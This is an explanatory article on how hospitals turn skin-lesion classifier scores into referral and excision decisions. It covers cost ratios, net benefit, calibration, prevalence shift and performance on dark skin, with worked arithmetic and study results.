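# Skin-cancer classifiers in hospitals: setting and auditing the costs behind their decisions

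## How a skin-lesion classifier's score becomes a decision

A skin-lesion classifier is a program that takes an image of a mark on the skin and gives a probability or score for each diagnosis on its list. Most are convolutional neural networks trained on thousands of labelled photographs. Doctors and health services use them to help decide which patients need a specialist, which need an operation and which can go home.

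If the classifier puts the chance of melanoma at 6%, someone still has to choose between operating and sending a letter of reassurance. That choice depends on how many needless operations they are prepared to carry out for each cancer found. Every rule for acting on the scores implies such a number. Often nobody has written it down, but anyone who knows the rule can work it out with simple arithmetic.

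### The lesions and the clinics

Melanoma, a cancer of the pigment-making cells, is the diagnosis doctors most fear missing, because it can spread early and kill. Squamous cell carcinoma, which grows from the outer layer of the skin, spreads less often. Basal cell carcinoma is more common than either. It grows slowly and damages the tissue around it, but rarely spreads. Actinic keratoses are scaly patches of sun-damaged skin. They are not cancers, but a small share turn into squamous cell carcinoma, and doctors usually treat them with a cream or by freezing. A naevus is an ordinary mole. Seborrhoeic keratoses are harmless warty growths that take up a lot of clinic time because some look like melanoma.

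Some mistakes about these lesions are more serious than others. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, the dermatologist Lynch (2026) tested several programs. He counted melanoma, the two carcinomas and actinic keratosis as lesions that nobody should discharge, and naevi and seborrhoeic keratoses as safe to discharge. This division is sensible, but it gives a missed actinic keratosis the same weight as a missed melanoma, and few patients would consider them equally serious.

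Doctors examine a suspicious lesion through a dermoscope, an illuminated magnifier that shows structures beneath the surface of the skin. With it they find more melanomas than with the naked eye and avoid cutting out some harmless lesions, although much depends on the examiner's experience. If doubt remains, the doctor takes a biopsy, removing part or all of the lesion for a pathologist to examine under a microscope. Excision, the removal of the whole lesion, is usually a small and safe operation, but it leaves a scar and takes surgical and laboratory time that another patient may need.

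Skin-lesion classifiers are used in general practice, remote triage and specialist clinics. In general practice, the user is a doctor with little training in dermoscopy. The review *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis* identifies DermaSensor, which measures scattered light instead of taking a photograph, as the first AI skin device that American regulators cleared for primary care physicians. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* describes a trial of a decision-support app in 36 Swedish primary-care centres. In remote triage, staff take images of the lesion and the patient may never meet a dermatologist. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that one such classifier, DERM, had gone live across 18 hospital trusts in south-east England. In the specialist clinic, a dermatologist has already judged the lesion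 suspicious and wants help deciding whether to cut. The share of lesions that are cancer differs greatly between these settings, and this affects almost every step described below.

### How accurate the classifiers are

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a classifier sorts lesions. Sensitivity is the share of cancers it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless lesions it does not flag.

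The best summary of current evidence is *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026), which pooled eleven prospective studies covering more than 2,500 patients. These studies followed patients as they came through a clinic instead of using archived pictures. For melanoma, classifiers working alone had a sensitivity of 80.9% (95% confidence interval 63.6% to 94.5%) and a specificity of 75.6%. Dermatologists had a sensitivity of 78.6% and a specificity of about 75%. On these figures, the two performed similarly, and either would miss about one melanoma in five.

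The averages may be misleading, though. The classifier figure is an unweighted mean of ten results, four of them from a single study of DERM, so a result based on 18 melanomas counts as much as one based on 140. The individual sensitivities range from 16.4% to 100%, and the specificities from 37.4% to 98.3%.

Two classifiers fall near opposite ends of the trade-off between catching melanomas and clearing other lesions. One is ADAE, an open-source program that won a public competition in 2020. In *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence*, Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023) tested it on 603 lesions that dermatologists at a New York cancer centre had already chosen for biopsy. It flagged 96.8% of the melanomas but cleared only 37.4% of the other lesions. The other classifier, from a trial by Menzies and colleagues that Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues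 include, flagged 9 of 55 melanomas and cleared 115 of 117 other lesions. Some of this gap surely reflects skill, but some reflects only where each program's cut-off lay. A second meta-analysis, *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, points to such a threshold effect. Its pooled figures for classifiers are 75.7% sensitivity and 85.9% specificity.

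The same pattern appears when programs and dermatologists assess the same patients. In the three studies that compared them directly, the programs had higher specificity and similar or lower sensitivity. In one of these, the classifier cleared 88.9% of the lesions that were not melanoma and caught 81.6% of the melanomas, while the dermatologists cleared 72.1% and caught 84.2%. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues suggest that dermatologists are cautious and tend to recommend a biopsy when in doubt. The results of a later, larger test fit this explanation. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports that PanDerm, a newer program, had a specificity of 94% for malignancy against 65% for physicians, while the most expert dermatologists had the highest sensitivity. So part of the apparent difference in ability may come from programs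 and dermatologists giving different weight to a missed cancer.

There are other reasons to treat these results with caution. Nine of the eleven pooled studies admitted only lesions that were pigmented or already under suspicion, which leaves out much of what a general practitioner sees. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues expect this to have raised measured sensitivity and lowered specificity. Only one trial measured dermatologists working together with a classifier, which is how most hospitals would want to use one, and the two meta-analyses give different figures for its sensitivity, 91.9% and 100%. General progress in AI also does not carry over to skin diagnosis without further work. Lynch tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, two leading general-purpose models of October 2026, on 200 biopsy-proven lesions, and each named the right diagnosis for about 42%. A small image network from 2015,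 which he had retrained on skin images, was right for 62%.

Patients can't work out from sensitivity and specificity alone how likely they are to have cancer after a given result. To show how this is calculated, we can imagine 1,000 patients with one lesion each, 40 of whom have cancer, and a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 75%, close to the pooled figures.

| | Cancer | Harmless | Total |
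|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 32 | 240 | 272 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 720 | 728 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Prevalence, the share of lesions in the group that are cancer, is 40 in 1,000, or 4%. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged lesions that are cancer, is 32 in 272, or 12%. The negative predictive value, the share of lesions called harmless that are harmless, is 720 in 728, or 98.9%.

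That last figure is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who discharged all 1,000 patients without looking at them would be right 96% of the time. Predictive values also change with prevalence, even when the classifier stays the same. If 200 of the 1,000 had cancer, as might happen in a specialist clinic, the positive predictive value would rise to 44% and the negative predictive value would fall to 94%, so six in every hundred patients sent home would have cancer. A negative predictive value from one kind of clinic therefore can't be applied to another unless the reader knows the prevalence in both.

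### From a loss matrix to a threshold

The table of 1,000 patients contains eight missed cancers (false negatives) and 240 needless referrals (false positives). These errors do different harm. NICE, which advises the health service in England on treatments and devices, lists anxiety and possibly unnecessary procedures as harms of false positives, and delayed diagnosis and worse outcomes as harms of false negatives. It considers the harms of false negatives potentially the greater safety concern. Deciding whether the results in the table are acceptable requires a judgment about how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless referral.

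A loss matrix does this. It is a table giving the harm of each action for each true diagnosis. The simplest has two actions and two diagnoses, and takes one unneeded referral as its unit of harm:

| | Cancer | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Refer | 0 | 1 |
| Discharge | R | 0 |

R is the cost ratio, the number of unneeded referrals or biopsies that one takes to be as bad as one missed cancer. Now let p be the probability that a particular lesion is cancer. If the doctor discharges the patient, the expected loss is p × R, because with probability p there is a cancer and the loss is R. If the doctor refers, the expected loss is (1 − p) × 1. Referral is the better choice when

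p × R > 1 − p,

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > 1 / (1 + R).

The right-hand side is the threshold, the probability of cancer above which the rule refers or excises. With R = 49 the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. With R = 19 it is 5%, with R = 9 it is 10%, and with R = 1 it is 50%. (The figure 49 counts only the unneeded procedures. A doctor working at exactly that threshold does fifty biopsies, of which one finds a cancer.)

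The zeros in the matrix don't affect the decision, even though referral does burden a patient who has cancer and now faces surgery, because only the difference in harm between the two actions in each column matters. If a is the extra harm of referring a harmless lesion rather than discharging it, and b is the extra harm of discharging a cancer rather than referring it, then the threshold is a / (a + b) and R is b / a. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the general result for machine learning that decisions based on a two-by-two matrix depend on only one number derived from its four entries.

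Elkan also warns that it is easy to measure different entries in a cost matrix from different starting points. In his example, a well-known bank-loan dataset, the matrix gives a loss of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank's money is unchanged in both cases. A hospital could make the same mistake by including the cost of cancer surgery when a patient is referred but omitting it when a patient is discharged in error, since that patient will probably need surgery later, and more of it.

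The idea was used in medicine before it was used in computing. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer asked how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate their answer as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the harm of treating one who doesn't. B/H is the cost ratio. Pauker and Kassirer also derived two thresholds for cases where a diagnostic test is available. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without testing above the upper one.

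Djulbegovic and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians have not used the model widely, partly because the thresholds it yields often look implausible compared with what doctors actually do. They add the condition that the harms must not depend on the probability itself. A skin cancer diagnosis based on pathology meets this condition well enough.

### Every threshold implies a cost ratio

The formula can also be used to calculate R from a threshold. Someone who refers at a threshold t is acting as if R = (1 − t) / t, even if they never considered R. Vickers and Elkin based the evaluation method in *Decision curve analysis* (2006) on the observation that we can infer how a patient weighs the two kinds of error from the probability at which they would accept treatment.

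*Development and external validation of prediction algorithms to improve early diagnosis*, a study of cancer prediction in general, classed people as high risk at a predicted probability of 3% or more, in line with current UK guidelines. This threshold implies a cost ratio of 97/3, or about 32, between a missed cancer and a false alarm.

Many classifiers come with a threshold of 0.5. Two of the five classifier studies that Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues pooled used it. If a score of 0.5 means an even chance of cancer, then R = 1, and a missed melanoma counts as no worse than a needless biopsy. Dermatologists are unlikely to accept that weighting. The threshold is usually a default. Elkan points out that standard learning methods aim to maximize accuracy and so implicitly decide at 0.5. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, so it gives both errors the same weight.

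The classifier in *MDSkin-Net* (2026) had a sensitivity of 52.1% and a specificity of 94.8% at its default threshold of 0.5, on a public test set in which 19.5% of lesions were malignant. The paper calls this "a conservative operating point", meaning that it gives few false alarms, though a patient might take "conservative" to mean that it misses few cancers. Per 1,000 such lesions, the program would miss 93 cancers and spare 763 people with harmless lesions a referral, or about eight people for each missed cancer. Anyone whose cost ratio is above about eight would therefore do better to refer everybody than to use the program at that threshold. The paper does say that users can move the threshold, and it recommends expert review after the program has sorted the lesions. But a hospital that installed the program and left the settings alone would have adopted a cost ratio that nobody there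 had discussed.

Developers sometimes fix a sensitivity instead of a probability, and then the cost ratio is harder to see. Marchetti and colleagues had set ADAE's cut-off in advance, at the score that should catch 95% of melanomas. Of the 603 lesions, 193 fell below it, and three of these were melanomas. Obeying the program would thus have spared 190 biopsies at the price of three missed melanomas, an exchange of 63 to one. (This is an average over everything below the line. Lesions just under the cut-off are more suspicious than the rest, so the exchange there is less favourable.)

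Unlike a probability threshold, a sensitivity target doesn't imply a fixed cost ratio, because the ratio depends on how common melanoma is. Melanoma made up 16% of the lesions in that study. In a clinic where it made up 4%, the same program with the same cut-off would imply a ratio of about 280 to one. A hospital that copies the target to a clinic with a different melanoma rate therefore changes how heavily it weighs a missed cancer, even if the settings stay the same.

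### Net benefit

Once R is on the table, one can ask whether a classifier does more good than harm. Net benefit is the usual measure. It takes the true positives, subtracts the false positives after weighting them by the cost ratio, and divides by the number of patients assessed:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × (1 / R).

Since 1/R equals t / (1 − t), papers often write the formula with the threshold t instead of R. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares the formula to calculating the profit of a wine merchant who buys in euros and sells in dollars. Cancers found are the income, unneeded procedures are the expenditure, and R is the exchange rate between them.

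For the 1,000 patients in the first table, with R = 49, the net benefit is 32/1,000 − (240/1,000)/49 = 0.032 − 0.005 = 0.027. This is equivalent to finding 27 cancers in every 1,000 patients and referring nobody else. At this cost ratio, the classifier is better than referring nobody, which has a net benefit of zero, and better than referring all 1,000, which finds all 40 cancers but sends 960 people unnecessarily, for a net benefit of 0.020. Referring everyone would be better if R were above 90, because the classifier misses eight cancers while sparing 720 people an unnecessary referral, or 90 people for each missed cancer.

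A decision curve repeats this calculation over a range of thresholds and plots the results, so readers who disagree about the threshold can each look up the result for their own. Marchetti and colleagues drew one for thresholds from 2% to 20% (cost ratios from 49 down to 4). Across this wide range, the decisions that dermatologists said they would make after seeing ADAE's scores did at least as well as biopsying every lesion.

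At a 5% threshold, the reported gain was equivalent to 15 to 20 fewer unneeded biopsies per 100 lesions with no melanoma missed. "No melanoma missed" is part of the equivalence; the dermatologists would actually have left four melanomas without a biopsy and spared 171 harmless lesions. Every lesion in the study was biopsied, so no patient came to harm. At R = 19, four missed melanomas count as much as 76 unneeded biopsies. Subtracting 76 from 171 leaves 95, or about 16 per 100 lesions. A higher R gives a smaller gain from the same data, and at an R of about 43 the gain disappears.

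The lowest reasonable threshold depends on the procedure. Vickers and colleagues think 2% or 3% would be hard to justify for a prostate biopsy, which is painful and carries a risk of sepsis, but might be plausible for a skin biopsy. They leave the choice within the plausible range to doctors and their patients. It is harder to say who should choose when a machine applies one threshold to thousands of people.

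### Three actions and three diagnoses

Clinics have more options than discharge and surgery. A doctor who is fairly sure that a lesion is an actinic keratosis, for example, will freeze it or prescribe a cream. A single threshold can't choose among three actions, but the best choice is still the one with the lowest expected loss. The losses below are invented for illustration and measured in units of one unneeded excision.

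| | Melanoma | Actinic keratosis | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge | 50 | 2 | 0 |
| Local treatment | 60 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Excision | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |

Treating a melanoma locally has a higher loss (60) than discharging the patient (50), on the assumption that a cream or freezing can clear the surface while the tumour keeps growing beneath, leaving both patient and doctor reassured. Excising an actinic keratosis has a loss of 0.7 rather than 1 because the lesion did need treatment, but a milder one.

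Suppose that a classifier gives a lesion an 8% chance of being melanoma, a 30% chance of being an actinic keratosis and a 62% chance of being benign. The expected loss of each action is the sum of its three losses, each multiplied by the matching probability:

- Discharge: 0.08 × 50 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.62 × 0 = 4.6
- Local treatment: 0.08 × 60 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.62 × 0.5 = 5.11
- Excision: 0.08 × 0 + 0.30 × 0.7 + 0.62 × 1 = 0.83

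Excision is the right choice by a wide margin, although the lesion is probably benign and melanoma is the least likely of the three diagnoses. Elkan gives the similar example of a bank that declines a very large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate.

But some classifiers report only the likeliest diagnosis. In the trial by Menzies and colleagues, one of the two programs chose the likeliest of seven diagnoses, and it caught 28 of 55 melanomas. For the invented lesion, such a program would report "benign". A doctor who took that label at face value would discharge the patient without seeing the 8% probability that should have decided the matter. The expected loss of discharge is more than five times that of excision.

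Elkan offers a check on any larger matrix. If one action's loss is at least as high as another's in every column, the rule never needs to choose it, and either an entry is wrong or the action is unnecessary. The invented matrix passes, since each action has the lowest loss for one diagnosis. However, the number of entries grows quickly. Three actions and the seven diagnostic categories that DERM uses would need 21 losses, each a judgement about harm on which reasonable doctors could differ.

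### Calibration

All of this arithmetic assumes that the classifier is well calibrated, which means that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 5% of the lesions scored 5% are cancer. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) write this condition as P(Y = 1 | s(x)) = s(x). Among all the lesions x that receive a score s(x), the proportion with cancer (Y = 1) equals that score.

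Calibration is separate from the ability to tell lesions apart. A program that gave every patient in the first table a score of 4% would be perfectly calibrated but useless. A program can also rank lesions very well by suspicion and still assign them the wrong risks. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a good model's predictions by ten. The order of the patients stays the same, as does every measure that depends only on order, but a man whose risk of cancer is 40% is now told it is 4% and decides against a biopsy.

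Flores and colleagues show that when a hospital uses one fixed threshold, it is enough for a lesion's score to fall on the same side of the threshold as its actual risk. If the hospital refers at 2%, scoring a 50% risk as 70% does little harm, because the patient is referred either way. If the threshold may move, or if prevalence is uncertain, the probabilities need to be accurate over a correspondingly wider range. For skin cancer, accuracy matters most at the smallest probabilities, where a study needs a great many lesions to tell 1% from 3%.

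Suppose the classifier understates the invented lesion's probability of melanoma tenfold, giving 0.8% instead of the true 8%, and the rest is shared between the other two diagnoses in the same proportion as before. The expected losses now appear to be 1.05 for discharge, 0.81 for local treatment and 0.90 for excision, so the rule picks local treatment. But the patient's real chance of melanoma is still 8%, so the real expected loss of local treatment is 5.11, the highest of the three options.

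## When a classifier's probabilities are wrong

A wrong probability does harm only if it changes a decision. For the invented lesion, which has an 8% chance of melanoma, the decision would still be excision if the classifier put that chance at 5% or even 2%. If the probability of actinic keratosis stays at 30%, the rule switches to local treatment only when the classifier's probability of melanoma drops below about 0.9%.

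Suppose the classifier gives 0.5% for melanoma, 30% for actinic keratosis and 69.5% for benign. The rule then uses the middle column of this table, but the patient faces the losses in the right-hand column.

| Action | Expected loss if melanoma is 0.5% likely | Expected loss if melanoma is 8% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge | 0.85 | 4.60 |
| Local treatment | 0.65 | 5.11 |
| Excision | 0.91 | 0.83 |

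The rule again leads to local treatment. Among 1,000 such patients, 80 have a melanoma, and all 80 go home undiagnosed after being given a cream or having the patch of skin frozen.

Overstating the risk leads to unnecessary surgery. If the true probability of melanoma is 0.5% and the classifier gives 8%, the rule calls for excision, with an expected loss of 0.91 instead of 0.65. Of 1,000 such patients, 695 have a harmless lesion removed and 300 have surgery for a patch that a cream would have cleared. The other five have melanomas removed, which the 0.91 takes into account. The extra loss is 0.26 per patient, compared with 4.28 when the risk is understated, so an understatement does about seventeen times as much harm. But a clinic that sees mostly harmless lesions could easily have seventeen overstated risks for every understated one, and overstatements would then do about as much harm in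 total.

### Too many cancers in the archive

Classifiers usually learn from archives that contain far more cancer than a clinic sees. HAM10000, one of the most widely used, is a public collection of 10,015 dermoscopic images. Pathirana, Munasinghe and Alwis (2026), in *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion*, count a melanoma, a basal cell carcinoma or a pre-malignant lesion in 19.5% of its images. Han, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Planet-wide performance of a skin disease AI algorithm validated in Korea*, note that most test sets have fewer than ten benign lesions for each malignant one. Among 1.69 million requests to their public web app, the top prediction was cancer in 2.6% of those from North America and 0.9% of those from Africa. Nobody confirmed these predictions by biopsy, so they only roughly indicate the true rate, but it is surely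 well below 20%.

A network trained on an archive picks up the archive's cancer rate along with the appearance of cancer. To see what this does to a score, it helps to work in odds, the probability of cancer divided by the probability of no cancer. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing an image equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common such an image is among cancers than among harmless lesions. A move to another clinic changes the odds before the image and leaves the likelihood ratio alone. So the correction is

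corrected odds = odds of the score × (prevalence odds in the clinic / prevalence odds in the archive).

A model trained on an archive with 20% prevalence might give a score of 15% to a patient at a clinic with 2% prevalence. The odds of the score are 0.15/0.85, or 0.176. The prevalence odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, for the archive and 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204, for the clinic. The corrected odds are 0.176 × 0.0204/0.25 = 0.0144, or a probability of about 1.4%. At a threshold of 2%, the clinic would refer the patient to a specialist based on the uncorrected score but send the patient home based on the corrected one.

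The image was mild evidence against cancer, because its score of 15% was below the archive's average of 20%. In this clinic, only scores above 20% correspond to a risk above 2%. Without the correction, the clinic would needlessly refer everyone who scores between 2% and 20%.

The same mistake in the other direction leads to missed cancers. If a model's probabilities are correct for general practice at 2% prevalence, and a specialist clinic with 20% prevalence adopts it unchanged, the clinic will discharge patients who score 1.4% even though about 15% of them have cancer.

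Flores and colleagues, who describe this correction for clinical models in general, note that developers often train on a more even mix of diagnoses than the clinic will see, to help the network learn the rare ones. But if half the training images show cancer, a score of 50% in a clinic with 2% prevalence corresponds to a 2% probability of cancer.

The correction assumes that cancers look the same in the archive and the clinic, and that harmless lesions do too, so that only their proportions differ. Flores and colleagues state this assumption and think it reasonable for many medical problems. It is doubtful in dermatology, because the harmless lesions that a general practitioner sees include rashes and infections that cancer archives hardly contain.

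### Reliability diagrams, slopes and temperatures

Prevalence is only one source of error. Finding the others requires comparing scores with outcomes, usually in a reliability diagram. The analyst groups lesions by score, then plots the share of each group that turned out to be cancer against the group's average score. If the scores are right, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below it mean that the scores overstate the risk.

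Two numbers summarise the picture. The analyst fits a line through the logarithms of the odds:

log(true odds) = a + b × log(odds of the score).

Here a is the calibration intercept and b is the calibration slope. Perfectly calibrated scores have a = 0 and b = 1. An error in prevalence multiplies every score's odds by the same factor, so it changes only the intercept. The move from 20% to 2% prevalence gives an intercept of −2.5 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme: high scores are too high and low scores are too low. Neural networks are often overconfident in this way, and for skin cancer the scores that are too low are the dangerous ones because they can lead to a missed cancer.

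The standard way to correct a classifier's probabilities is temperature scaling. Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026), in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, describe it as dividing the network's raw outputs by a single number T before turning them into probabilities. The developer chooses the T that best fits a set of labelled images kept out of training. With two diagnoses and a T of 2.5, a probability of 0.5% becomes 11% and one of 99.5% becomes 89%. The most likely diagnosis stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Decisions can change, though, because a hospital with a 2% referral threshold would discharge a patient at 0.5% and refer the same patient at 11%.

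Temperature scaling can't correct an error in prevalence. A temperature above 1 pulls every two-class score towards 50%, so it would raise the score of 15% that should fall to 1.4%. Platt scaling, an older method, fits the slope and intercept together, so it can correct both overconfidence and an error in prevalence if it has labelled cases from the new clinic.

Most papers report one figure, the expected calibration error (ECE). It is the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy across the groups in a reliability diagram, weighted by the size of each group:

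ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of lesions in group b and N is the total. Pathirana and colleagues computed it for a classifier trained and tested on HAM10000, using 15 groups of equal width. Temperature scaling with T = 2.5 cut the ECE from 5.18% to 0.91%, which looks excellent.

In this common form, the ECE uses only the probability of the most likely diagnosis, so it is of little use for judging missed melanomas. With seven diagnoses, the largest probability is always at least 14%, so when a lesion is labelled "benign", a melanoma probability of 0.5% or 8% doesn't enter the calculation. Pathirana and colleagues also give a figure for melanoma alone, which was still 4.4% after scaling. An average gap of 4.4 percentage points is more than twice a 2% threshold.

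Equal-width groups make this problem worse. With 15 groups, the lowest covers every score from 0 to 6.7%, which includes most of the thresholds a skin clinic might choose. Overstated and understated risks within that group cancel out. Flores and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the ECE is not a proper scoring rule, meaning a measure on which a forecaster can expect to do best only by giving the true probabilities. Even the useless program that gives every patient the average risk would have an ECE of zero.

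### Why the AUC stays high

The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the most quoted measure of a classifier's quality. It is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, distorting the scores without changing their order leaves it unchanged. According to Flores and colleagues, the AUC measures how good a program would be if someone had already calibrated it perfectly.

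In an experiment from October 2026, reported in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues trained a classifier to choose among melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, naevus and benign keratosis. They used 11,259 training images from HAM10000 and a second dermoscopic archive. They then tested the classifier, without adjusting it, on 1,376 smartphone photographs from a third collection, and averaged the results of five training runs.

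For melanoma, the AUC was 0.862 on the archive's test images and 0.863 on the phone photographs, but sensitivity fell from 66.7% to 41.2%. The program ranked melanomas against other lesions as well as before, but its scores had shifted relative to one another, and it labelled 43% of the melanomas in the phone photographs as naevi. The phone collection held only 52 melanomas, so the exact figures are imprecise, but a fall of 25 points is hard to attribute to chance alone.

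Shakir and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 6.1% on the archive and 21.1% on the phone photographs. Temperature scaling, fitted on archive images, reduced these to 3.4% and 11.6%, which left the error on phone photographs still nearly twice the original error on archive images.

The mix of diagnoses also differed. Melanoma made up 14.4% of the archive images but 3.8% of the phone photographs, while basal cell carcinoma rose from 5.3% to 61.4%. To measure the effect, Shakir and colleagues drew equal numbers of each diagnosis from both sets and compared them again. They used macro-F1, a score that combines the share of each diagnosis that the program finds with the share of its labels that are right, averaged over the diagnoses. The gap between the archive images and the phone photographs shrank from 19.4 points to 14.8, so the mix of diagnoses explains about a quarter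 of the decline. The odds correction could have recovered some of that quarter. The rest of the decline came from differences in the photographs and patients.

General-purpose chatbots are also better at ranking lesions by risk than at deciding which ones are melanoma. *From ABCD to AI* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.75 to 0.80 for several chatbots, but the best sensitivity was 52%. Its figures measure accuracy and don't show whether the stated probabilities were right.

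### The same lesion in another photograph

Even within one clinic on the same day, a classifier can give different scores to different images of the same lesion. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021) built networks to tell melanomas from naevi and confirmed that they matched dermatologists on standard test sets. They then rotated and flipped the test images and altered the brightness and contrast. These changes produced a wrong answer for between 6.5% and 22% of lesions, depending on the test set. The researchers had used the same kinds of alteration in training so that they would not affect the networks' answers.

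Repeated photographs had a larger effect. In a set of lesions that a San Francisco veterans' hospital had assessed remotely, 79 had more than one picture from the same visit. At a threshold of 20.9%, which gave the network the same sensitivity as dermatologists, it called 24 of the 79 (30%) melanoma from one picture but not from another. Altering an image typically changed the score little, by a median of 1.4 percentage points. With a 20.9% threshold, a change of that size matters only for lesions that score close to it. It would matter much more at a clinic that refers at 2%, unless low scores also vary less.

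Young and colleagues also measured calibration. After temperature scaling on their own development images, they expected 90.7% of the network's answers on the veterans' lesions to be right, but 77.2% were. The networks date from 2021, so these percentages can't be applied to newer programs. But Shakir and colleagues found the same pattern five years later, when a calibration that held on the developer's images failed on someone else's. Young and colleagues concluded that developers have to calibrate on samples of the patients who will use the program.

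### Lesions outside the training set

A classifier divides 100% among the diagnoses on its list, even when the lesion is something else and all of them are wrong. Young and colleagues tested this on 132 actinic keratoses and 1,518 seborrhoeic keratoses, which their networks had not been trained on. The main network's confidence in "melanoma" for these lesions was statistically indistinguishable from its confidence for real melanomas. In the loss matrix, this error corresponds to giving an excision to a patient who needed a cream. The team also trained versions of the networks that could decline to answer, but these declined no more often on these lesions than on melanomas.

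For programs that cover more conditions, the difficulty is that some are rare. In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) tested a Google model that covers 419 skin conditions on 2,500 cases from 22 clinics around San Francisco. They counted an answer as right if the correct diagnosis was among the model's first three. The model was right on 83% of cases like those in its training data. On the new cases, it was right for 74% of photographs taken by clinicians and 71% of those sent in by patients. When the researchers resampled the new cases to match the training mix of conditions, the figures rose to 84% and 79%, so most of the drop came from the difference in mix.

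Recalibration was part of the remedy. Rikhye and colleagues used a fifth of the new cases to rescale the scores for each of 11 categories of condition. Without any retraining, this raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points on clinicians' photographs and 8 on patients'. A single temperature could not have raised accuracy, because it never changes the order of the diagnoses, as separate adjustments for each category can. Adding the rarer conditions to the training data brought larger gains. These results all measure accuracy, though, and the paper does not report calibration error before or after the rescaling.

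The PanDerm figures in the previous section come from the most demanding recent test of unusual lesions, which Anriot and colleagues published in *JAMA Dermatology* in 2026. According to LaGrego, 652 physicians took part between March 2023 and August 2025, using a bank of 1,117 standard cases. The organisers deliberately included uncommon and difficult lesions and kept images of uneven quality, as is typical in clinics. Each case included a photograph, a dermoscopic image and the patient's history, and physicians had to choose among nine categories.

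| Reader | Correct category |
|---|---|
| First-generation neural network | 56.7% |
| Physicians with under 1 year of dermoscopy | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| PanDerm with photographs and patient data | 66.3% |
| PanDerm with dermoscopic images only | 72.2% |
| Physicians with over 10 years of dermoscopy | 74.2% |

PanDerm performed worse when given more information, which would be unexpected in a physician. Practical Dermatology's *Study* (2026) reports that Anriot and colleagues named rare and atypical lesions among the current limits of such programs.

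On the simpler task of telling benign from malignant lesions, the dermoscopic version of PanDerm had an AUC of 0.91, a specificity of 94% and a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, so PanDerm's sensitivity must have been about 70%, which means it missed roughly three cancers in ten. Given its AUC, PanDerm could presumably have caught more cancers at a lower threshold, but with more false alarms. Choosing that threshold in advance would require trustworthy probabilities, and the study's endpoints were accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, not calibration.

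### Dark skin

Archives also contain few pictures of dark skin. To test the effect, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, assembled the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) dataset from pictures of lesions that Stanford clinics had biopsied between 2010 and 2020. The first version had 440 images, including 208 of light skin (types I and II on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale), 49 of which showed cancers, and 207 of dark skin (types V and VI), 48 of which did. The researchers matched lesions in the two groups by diagnosis as far as they could, so a different mix of diseases should not explain a difference in classifier performance between them.

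They tested three programs with the thresholds that had come from each program's original data, as a hospital buying a product would.

| Program | AUC on original data | AUC on DDI | AUC, light skin | AUC, dark skin | Sensitivity, light skin | Sensitivity, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 41% | 12% |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 69% | 23% |
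| HAM 10000 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 4% in all | 4% in all |

Part of the general decline comes from the choice of lesions. Doctors seldom biopsy a plainly harmless mole, so the benign lesions in DDI are the confusing ones. This can't explain the gap between light and dark skin, because doctors biopsied the lesions in both groups.

The table shows two different failures. DeepDerm ranked lesions on dark skin no better than chance, and recalibration can't fix a program that can't tell the lesions apart. The program trained on HAM10000 ranked lesions best of the three, yet it caught about 4 of the 98 cancers, compared with 68% of those in its own test images. Its threshold was too high for the new images, and a lower one would have caught many of the cancers it missed. Daneshjou and colleagues reported AUC and sensitivity and did not measure calibration, but a carried-over threshold that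 fails this badly is a strong sign of miscalibration.

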